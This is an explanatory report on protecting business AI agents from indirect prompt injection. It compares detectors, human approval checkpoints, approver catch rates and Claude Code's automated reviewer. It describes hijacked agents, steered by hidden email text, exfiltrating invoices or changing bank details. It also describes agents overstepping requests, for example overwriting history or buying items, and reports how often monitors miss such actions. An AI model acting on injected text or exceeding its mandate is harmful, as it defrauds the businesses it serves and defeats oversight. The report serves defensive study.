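One person could review 12 alerts in an hour. But nobody checks the fifth injected call, so it matters a great deal which actions are watched. The second row's false-alarm rate is also optimistic, because risky calls look more like attacks than routine ones do. The last row uses a rate about 3.3 times as high. That ratio comes from a test of one real detector, which flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks.

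### How well do detectors work in tests?

The detector in the example is better than most that researchers have tested under similar conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven earlier evaluations. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal sessions, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. A detector can do well in such a test and still produce more false alerts than a security team can handle.

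The researchers then ran their own tests, mainly on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They used the measured catch rates and false-positive rates to work out what would happen if attacks succeeded in 2% of sessions, or 20 in every 1,000.

| Detector | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Real alerts |
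|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and simple behaviour | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 15 |
| Order of tool calls and simple behaviour | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 14 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 17 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 17 |

The first detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it raised about 12 false alerts for every real one. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can't show how many alerts will be false. If 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, only 0.4% of this detector's alerts would be real.

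A detector that read the full text of each session scored a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999. But it had learned quirks of the data, such as the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues ran the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, every one scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. A detector that scores 99% on a vendor's benchmark therefore may not do as well on a customer's agents.

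New tools can also cause false positives. Hiding the names of all the tools, so that the first detector recognised none of them, raised its false-positive rate from 19% to 66%. Training detectors with some tool names missing reduced the problem. A company that regularly connects its agents to new services would need to retest its detector as it adds them.

AlignmentCheck, which the researchers had not trained on either collection, performed better. On AgentDojo it scored about 0.93 with either model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones, so if 2% of sessions were attacked, about a third of its alerts would be correct. On AgentDrift, the same monitor flagged 31% of harmless sessions. The AgentDojo result may be inflated because Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, and the 3.8% figure is based on only 392 harmless sessions.

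Results for other detectors are just as uneven. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes two that work on OpenTelemetry traces. One, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. The other, built to find silent failures, detected up to 98% of them, but this rate does not measure false alerts.

None of these results measures how soon a security team would learn of an attack. Abbasi and colleagues scored only finished sessions, and AgentTracer starts after someone has noticed a problem. The only evidence on speed comes from individual cases, such as Datadog's alert 33 seconds after the first malicious change and the 20 days that passed at Cline.

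The researchers advise companies to check a detector's alert threshold on their own traffic before trusting it. The firm in the example could estimate the false-positive rate within days by reviewing a sample of alerts. The catch rate is harder to measure because the firm wouldn't know how many attacks the detector missed. It would have to plant harmless test injections among its agents' ordinary work and count how many raised an alert.

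## Where do companies place human approval, and what does the approver see?

Where a company puts an approval checkpoint determines how many decisions people have to make and how much they know when they make them.

### Where the person comes in

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. With this design, nobody has to work out in advance which actions are dangerous, but the user has to judge each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests. The company has since made automated checking the default.

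A company can instead have someone approve the agent's plan as a whole. For the morning's supplier mail, the accounts agent might propose to read new messages, update payment terms and send confirmations. If it drafts this plan before opening any mail, the hidden paragraph can't influence the plan. The approval protects the company only if the software then enforces the plan, for example by stopping the agent when it tries to open last year's invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. But a plan made this early will be vague, so the person who approves "update supplier records" doesn't yet know which records will change, or to what.

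With a risk threshold, the agent does routine work alone and waits for approval only before actions that the company considers dangerous. Approvers make fewer decisions, and each is more likely to matter. But someone has to set the threshold in advance, and the agent takes any action below it without approval.

The employee who gave the agent its task may be a poor judge of the most serious actions, because they want the job finished and may have read the same misleading email. A company can require approval from a colleague, or confirmation through a channel that the email's sender doesn't control. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, which describes an agent that turns emailed supplier invoices into drafts, notes that companies usually verify a new supplier's bank account by calling the supplier's finance department. In many places, they must do this to pass an audit.

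The six agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence that an action is safe if they run the same model and read the same email.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards suits work that someone can undo. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the current project without a check, since the user can inspect the changes later through version control. The accounts agent could likewise change payment terms during the day and give an employee a list of the changes every evening. That employee would need the old values, a working way to restore them, and enough time to act before the changes take effect.

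### Setting the threshold

The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They give system resets, deleting critical records, and "network egress" (sending data out of the network) as examples of actions that need a checkpoint. For a business agent, this means considering whether the company can undo the action, how much money is involved, how sensitive the data is, and whether anything leaves the organisation.

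Reversibility is a good place to start, because it determines whether a later review could do the same job. Value can then set the amount above which a person must look. Let p be the chance that an attacker injected the action, c the reviewer's catch rate, and L the loss if the action goes through. Approval pays for itself when

p × c × L > the cost of one decision.

At $60 an hour, a reviewer's 30-second decision costs 50 cents. If attackers inject five in every 100,000 calls and the reviewer catches all of them, approval is worthwhile only if each attack would cause more than $10,000 in losses. If the reviewer checks only the 2,000 risky calls in the earlier example, four of which were injected, the break-even loss falls to $250 per attack. Both figures double if the reviewer catches only half the attacks. Approval also stops some of the agent's ordinary mistakes, which lowers the break-even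 loss.

Companies have to consider both how sensitive the data is and where it is going. Moving last year's invoices between two internal folders is harmless, but emailing them to a stranger is a leak. The company therefore has to define which destinations count as internal. By default, Claude Code's auto mode counts only the code repository the user is working in. Users can add their company's own storage and services, and auto mode treats everything else as a possible destination for stolen data.

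Auto mode also sorts actions before anyone reviews them. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review, and so do edits within the project. Shell commands, web requests, connections to outside services and most other actions go to an automated reviewer with more than 20 default rules on what to block. The software involves a person only after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and it ends the session if no one is available. A company could use the same sorting to decide which actions go to a human reviewer.

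Limits on single actions should come with limits on daily totals, since many small payments can add up to a large loss.

### The accounts agent, step by step

| Step | Can the company undo it? | What is at stake | Does anything leave? | Reasonable checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's email | Nothing to undo | Nothing yet, though hostile text enters here | No | None |
| Draft a reply | Yes | Nothing until someone sends it | No | None |
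| Send the reply | No | Any data in the message | Yes | Approval for attachments or new addresses, none for a standard confirmation |
| Change payment terms | Yes | Timing of payments | No | Daily review |
| Change bank details | Yes, until the next payment run | Every later payment to that supplier | Not yet | A second person calls the supplier on a number already on file |
| Release a payment | Often not | The amount paid | Yes | Approval above a set amount, and for any first payment to a new account |

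Companies should call a supplier to confirm new bank details when the details change, even though an employee can restore the old account number in seconds. Reversibility alone would justify only a daily review, but a wrong number is hard to spot later. The person who releases the payment sees a familiar supplier and the right amount, and so has no reason to refuse. The payment screen should still show that the details changed recently.

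Drafting and sending emails should require separate permissions. If the agent can only save drafts, an injected instruction can make it write a bad email but not send it. The employee who presses "send" then becomes the checkpoint, even if nobody planned for one.

### What the approver needs to know

An approval prompt that reads "Allow the agent to send an email?" doesn't give the approver enough information to judge the action. A useful prompt would state what the action would do, where the data would go, and how the action relates to the user's request. In the case of the stolen invoices, it would say that the agent is trying to send all of last year's invoices to an address the company has never written to, and that the employee asked only for help with the morning's mail.

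An action's effect can be hard to see from the tool call alone. Anthropic instructs its automated reviewer to judge what an action will do, not how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to evaluate the script's contents. A human approver also needs those contents, or a reliable summary of them. The Model Context Protocol specification warns applications not to trust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless that description comes from a trusted server.

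The specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, so that users can notice if data is about to be sent somewhere it shouldn't go. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Because these are only recommendations and application developers design the approval screen, two products that support the same protocol can show an approver very different information.

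Approvers have the most trouble establishing whether an action follows from the user's request or from text the agent read. Asking the agent won't settle this, because if an attacker has hijacked the model, the same model writes the explanation. Anthropic's automated reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", and it removes tool results because hostile text enters through them. As a result, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

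An approver could safely see more than that if the screen separated the sources. It could show the employee's request in one place and the passage that prompted the action in another, with the sender's name. The approver would then read the supplier's request for a new bank account as the supplier's words, not the agent's finding. A persuasive email might still deceive the approver, so the phone call is still worth making.

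### What a single approval covers

A system can also apply an approval more broadly than the person intended. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through and found that the reviewer had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In others, it treated approval of a similar, earlier action as approval of the new one.

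The six agencies describe a related failure in a hypothetical customer support agent. The organisation grants a scheduling tool broad access when the system starts, and the agent keeps relying on that decision. After an attacker compromises the tool, the agent can use account functions that should have required fresh verification each time. An approval is safer when it covers one action with exact values, such as a specific account number for a specific supplier, and lapses if any value changes.

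Anthropic found that many users had given Claude Code standing permission to run whole classes of commands because it was convenient. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, because otherwise the commands most able to do damage would never reach the reviewer.

### An accounts agent on the market

Microsoft's Payables Agent resembles the invented accounts agent. It watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, identifies the supplier, and drafts an entry for the company's accounts. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent never posts an invoice by itself. Creating a supplier record and converting a draft into an invoice are considered high-risk and require a person's approval. If the agent creates a supplier record, the software blocks all invoices for that supplier until a person unblocks the supplier.

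The approver, whom Microsoft calls an agent supervisor, can open the original email and PDF and compare what the agent entered with what separate software extracted from the document. This helps supervisors see where a value came from. They can also view a timeline of every step the agent took.

Microsoft also recommends keeping the mailbox internal, so that employees forward invoices to it and have a chance to spot fraud before the agent reads them. Few other designs involve a person that early, but an employee who looks at a PDF still won't see white text on a white background.

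The weaker part is the agent's reasoning, which appears as a tip beside each field that needs review. Microsoft says the tips help users "gain trust and confidence in the agent's work". They help users catch ordinary mistakes, such as assigning an expense to the wrong account, but they could do harm in an injection attack, for the same reason Anthropic hid such text from its reviewer. The agent also has no anomaly detection, so supervisors can't rely on it to flag unusual invoices.

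Microsoft's FAQ requires a person to approve a draft before it becomes an invoice, but its overview makes review of the invoice details depend on the company's settings and the agent's confidence. It makes sense to add a review when the agent is uncertain, and the six agencies want agents to stop and ask in that case. But a hijacked agent may be confident, so confidence is a poor reason to skip a review. The agencies' rule that designers or operators decide what needs approval would also prevent an agent from skipping review on that basis.

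### Who asks for checkpoints

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, published on 1 May 2026, makes the most detailed official case for human approval, though it is not binding. It calls for approval before high-impact actions, and for people to be able to watch and interrupt a task while it runs and to audit and reverse its results afterwards. It also recommends that organisations decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's errors, and regularly test whether an agent can get around its approval steps.

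The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, uses milder wording. *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks and says that firms "may wish to consider" where to have a human in the loop. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later FINRA publication on how member firms use agents, states that it creates no new legal or regulatory requirements. Existing supervision rules still apply to whatever an agent does.

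FINRA's report for 2027 suggests safeguards that include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. A brokerage that followed the last suggestion wouldn't need a human to approve its agent's payments, because the agent couldn't reach the payment system.

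A checkpoint is also one way to follow OWASP's advice to limit what a fooled model can do.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will be binding, but only for high-risk systems. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article requires human approval before an action only for certain biometric identification systems, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

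The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Article 14 to the same dates as the logging duties, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that handles supplier payments is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the company decides whether a person approves the agent's actions, unless its auditors or a financial regulator insist on approval.

### What the gate costs

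For the firm whose agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, hours equal decisions multiplied by seconds per decision, divided by 3,600. The plan row assumes four tool calls per task, as in the accounts agent's ordinary run. The number of bank changes is invented.

| What people approve | Decisions a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 100,000 | 30 seconds | 833 |
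| One plan per task | 25,000 | 30 seconds | 208 |
| The 2,000 risky calls | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 17 |
| 1% of calls | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8 |
| 1% of calls, with time to read the source | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 83 |
| Bank changes, with a phone call | 20 | 10 minutes | 3 |

Approving everything would take more than 100 people working full time, which would defeat the purpose of having agents. Approving plans would take a quarter as many people, which is still more than most firms could spare. At 1%, 1,000 requests spread over an eight-hour day arrive every 29 seconds, so one reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each would fall behind even without breaks. Agents that work overnight would have to wait until morning for approval.

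In thirty seconds, an approver can read a recipient's address and an amount, but can't open the supplier's email and work out whether the employee's request covers what the agent wants to do. Allowing five minutes for that raises the staffing needed for the 1% gate tenfold, to about ten full-time reviewers. The phone calls about bank details take the longest per decision but only three hours a day in total, because there are few of them.

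Even if all five of the day's injected calls are among the 1,000 that reach the reviewer, the reviewer should approve the other 995, except for the few in which the agent itself made a mistake.

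## Do people catch the dangerous action?

In the largest published test, people approving a coding agent's actions stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. Smaller studies of people supervising agents report rates from 9% to 76%. These studies differ in how rare the dangerous actions were, how much explanation appeared on screen, and whether participants had to stop an action or only notice that something was wrong.

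### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published the largest test in August 2026, when it made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

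The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The margin of error on the human figure is about two percentage points, so chance can't account for the gap.

Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many mostly harmless actions, would produce this pattern. Differences between testers might contribute too, since people who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts.

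But fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session, when they had little reason to be tired. Breaks or shorter shifts might recover the 12 percentage points lost over a session, but the catch rate would still be only about 17%.

### Would a person and a reviewer together do better?

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

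| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either one could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110. Adding the person raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

The gain is small partly because testers did worst on the commands that auto mode missed. If testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, testers would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 16, but they stopped six. The commands that auto mode missed were presumably harder for people to recognise as well.

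The six agencies advise adding a human approver when the stakes are high. Based on these figures, that helps only if the approver has information the software lacks, such as what the supplier said over the phone.

### How far can the result be trusted?

Anthropic sells the product that did better, built the reviewer, paid for the study, and benefits when customers let agents run longer without stopping. It did not report how often testers refused harmless prompts, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

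The 89% may not carry over to other dangers either. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a rival reviewer, reports that with auto mode running, harm still occurred in about 15% of dangerous tasks on one test set and 63% on another.

People might catch more dangerous commands in real work than these testers did, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, and these testers still approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

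A larger difficulty in applying the study to business agents is that its commands were dangerous in themselves, while an injected action can look ordinary. Emailing an attachment to a supplier is part of an accounts agent's job, and only the recipient and the contents make it theft. That would make an injected action harder to catch than the commands in the study. But an accounts clerk probably understands "pay $40,000 to a new account" better than a tester understands a line of code, which would make it easier. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so 13.6% is a rough guide outside coding.

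### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people catch dangerous requests, because it measures how many requests they refuse, not which ones. At the firm's 1% gate, where five of the day's 1,000 requests are injected, a flawless approver would approve 99.5%, which is more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. An approver who refused 3% at random would match those users' rate, but would turn away about 30 harmless requests a day and stop an injected one about once a week. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment are much better evidence of inattention.

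*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but not that they are finding attacks, because a user can also reject a plan to have the work done differently.

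A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports that reading. It asked what makes them step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Reviewing the agent's plan won't reveal a step injected by email if the agent drafted the plan before opening any mail.

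### Turning the prompts off

Approval rates also leave out the prompts that users have switched off. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

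*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. Unclear prompts may lead users to let actions run without them, because people have little reason to keep reading prompts they can't evaluate.

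Experienced users turn approval prompts off more often, but they also interrupt the agent more. In an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, summarised by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. According to the newsletter, users are deliberately moving from checking each action to watching the whole run. Like an alert, watching helps only if the user has time to act before the harm is done.

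In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 36% for access to the internet or connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to approve at least one type of action without close review (61% against 67%).

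Developers who knew about the danger were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more. The percentages come from volunteers' self-reports, so they may not be exact, but they give no sign that awareness helps.

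### Supervising a hijacked agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real injection attack. Its 303 participants did office and everyday tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine scenarios used indirect prompt injection. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

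When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong, including those who were unsure, and 2.7% identified the attack. Of a second group, who saw a small reminder beside every response, 20% noticed something wrong. A third group had to acknowledge a dialog before continuing whenever the agent's output was suspicious. In that group, 25% noticed something wrong and 17.2% identified the attack.

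The email task is the closest to the accounts agent's job. A hostile message made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Interrupting participants raised the share who noticed from 9.3% to only 15%, whereas in an easier task, writing a cover letter, it rose from 6.3% to 40%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since it takes more work to establish whether an email is genuine than to see that a letter reads badly.

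The stronger warnings also often increased trust in the agent among people who saw them but missed the attack. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

The study measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they would have refused an action. Its exact percentages also warrant some caution because the paper reports groups of about 100 people each in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another.

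### Confident and wrong

People who miss a problem often feel sure that they checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide to success than confidence, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed.

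Some tasks contained an obvious failure instead. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one of these, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is only a hint, because these were ordinary bugs and the second figure comes from six people. If it holds, an obvious failure makes people more careful only until they next see correct code. If the firm's approvers checked its 2,000 risky calls a day, they would see about 500 harmless requests for every injected one.

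In three studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026), people missed errors in long records of an agent's work. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong, so a company can't rely on approvers' own sense of how well they are checking.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with misleading consent boxes. The agents avoided more of the tricks when a person supervised them, but supervising narrowed the person's attention and was mentally demanding.

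### What older warnings taught

Security researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier studies. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they look like familiar ones. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Akhawe and Felt's more encouraging 2013 field study found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design.

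Deciding whether to approve an agent's action is harder than responding to a browser warning. A browser warning is usually about the page in front of the user, but the safety of an agent's action can depend on an email the agent read ten steps earlier, which the approval prompt may not show.

### Do clearer prompts help?

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people catch dangerous actions by having 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals from a set of supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into the auditor's file. When the agent asks to send the file, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows what the file contains.

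Each group of 20 people saw a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

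Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with groups this small, the difference between the last two screens could be chance. Neither screen did better than the other on violations that depended on several linked steps. With the best screen, the median decision took about 30 seconds, the time assumed for the firm's approvers, because the software had already gathered the evidence.

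Half of the requests in this study were malicious, so participants had good reason to be suspicious throughout. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when attacks are rare. Their results are more useful for choosing between screens than for estimating how many attacks a screen will stop in everyday use.

Clearer screens also made people refuse more legitimate work. If the firm's approvers refused legitimate requests at the same 14.2% rate, they would turn away about 280 harmless requests a day out of 2,000 risky calls, though they would probably become less strict after weeks without an attack.

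### Do fewer prompts help?

One experiment reduced the number of approval prompts, which were in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The simulated agent overstepped by itself, without an attacker.

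People who were asked to approve or block each of 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had already let eight acceptable actions through, and blocked 53.9%. Cutting the prompts by nearly half therefore brought no visible benefit. But 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone, and seven of the second group's ten actions were overreaching, a far higher share than in a real working day.

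A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Most of the rest got through because participants approved it when asked. Yan had expected standing rules to give stronger protection, but an "ask" rule postpones the decision.

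Supporters of human approval usually have in mind a few serious requests a day, each with a clear account of its consequences, going to someone who would be held responsible for a mistake. No published study has tested that arrangement with attacks as rare as they are in practice. Attacks were rare in Anthropic's experiment, but it used ordinary approval prompts. The other two experiments used clear prompts, but problems were frequent.

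Low catch rates on approval prompts are also a poor guide to how well calling a supplier to confirm new bank details works. An employee who calls gets evidence from outside the agent and doesn't have to spot anything suspicious on the screen. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### What the firm's gate would stop

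Suppose the firm requires approval for its 2,000 risky calls a day. Approvers would then see four of the five injected actions. With a catch rate of 13.6%, they would stop 0.54 injected actions a day, or about one every two days.

| Who checks the risky calls | Catch rate | Injected actions stopped a day | Injected actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have already seen 50 prompts | 5% | 0.2 | 4.8 |
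| People, average in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| People with Hossain and colleagues' best screen | 75.8% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Auto mode and people | 89.6% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The third row is probably optimistic, since it comes from a study in which half the requests were malicious. The last two rows are based on the assumption that a reviewer built for coding would do as well on payments and email, which nobody has shown.

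An approval gate that misses most attacks can still be worth its cost. Checking 2,000 calls a day at 50 cents a decision costs $1,000. With perfect approvers, the gate would break even at a loss of $250 per attack. At a 13.6% catch rate, it breaks even at about $1,840, and a diverted supplier payment could easily exceed that. But the firm couldn't assume that an approved action was safe.

Even with the best screen, a persistent attacker would soon get an injected action approved. If approvers have a 75.8% chance of stopping each injected action, independently of the others, the chance that they stop five in a row is only 25%.

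A refusal is more useful if somebody investigates it. With one refusal every two days, the firm could learn of a campaign within its first week, trace the action to the hostile email and remove the same message from other inboxes. This requires a log that includes the text the agent read, and an approver who reports the request instead of just clicking "deny".

The firm can also measure its approvers' catch rate by planting harmless requests that look dangerous among the real ones. If it planted 50, approvers with a catch rate of 13.6% would stop about seven, and those with a rate of 75.8% would stop about 38, so even a small test would distinguish a weak approval step from a useful one. The firm should spread the test over several months and run it without notice, because approvers who expect it will read more carefully than usual.

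## What can stop an injected action that nobody notices?

Software can refuse a tool call before it runs, even if no person suspects an attack. A company can also withhold the access that an injected action would need, or build the agent so that outside text never determines which actions it takes. Refusals usually depend on a model, which sometimes makes mistakes. The other two controls are more reliable but limit what the agent can do.

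### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode in Claude Code is the best documented automated reviewer. Anthropic built it to stop dangerous actions whatever their cause, including prompt injection. But Anthropic tuned it on examples from internal testing, in which agents overstepped their instructions or made honest mistakes, because those were the examples it had.

Suppose the accounts agent ran under this system. When the agent fetches the supplier's email, a probe scans the text for signs of an attempt to hijack it. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning to the model's context window to treat the email with suspicion and keep to the employee's request. The email still reaches the model, so this step makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't block anything.

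The reviewer then examines the agent's tool calls, apart from the low-risk ones that auto mode always allows. A fast filter first reads the employee's messages and the tool calls and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. A blocked call goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the job.

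The reviewer never reads the supplier's email, so the hidden paragraph can't mislead it directly. The reviewer can still stop the theft of the invoices because the employee asked only for help with the mail, and sending a year of invoices to an unknown address goes far beyond that.

A changed bank account is harder to judge. The tool call contains a supplier and an account number, but it doesn't show whether the number came from a genuine notice, a forged one or hidden text. The reviewer would have to block every such change or rely on the agent.

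In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on overreaching actions when it received the agent's messages and the tool results in addition to the tool calls. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### Nine misses in 52 cases

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for this design on three sets of actions: harmless calls from its employees' work, overreaching actions from real sessions, and exfiltration attempts that Anthropic generated.

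| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic exfiltration attempts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look cut the number of wrongly blocked calls from 850 to 40, but it also let through some real exfiltration attempts. Of the 1,000 attempts, the fast filter missed 18 and the second look released another 39, so the system had already flagged about two thirds of those that got through.

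A company could use the fast filter alone for its riskiest calls. At the firm with 2,000 risky calls, this would wrongly block about 170 a day instead of eight, if the rates for coding also applied to its work.

The 17% figure is about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). If a revised reviewer missed five of the same 52, the difference could be a real improvement or chance.

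The cases Anthropic collected are also limited to dangerous actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. The reviewer's miss rate could be higher or lower on dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

The 5.7% figure is more precise (the range is about 4% to 7%), but it applies to attempts that Anthropic invented. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's study of human testers.

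Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with synthetic attacks placed in records of real coding work. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the reviewer. Some of the attacks were previously unseen, which makes the improvement more convincing. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The figure also isn't comparable with the 17%, because the actions were different.

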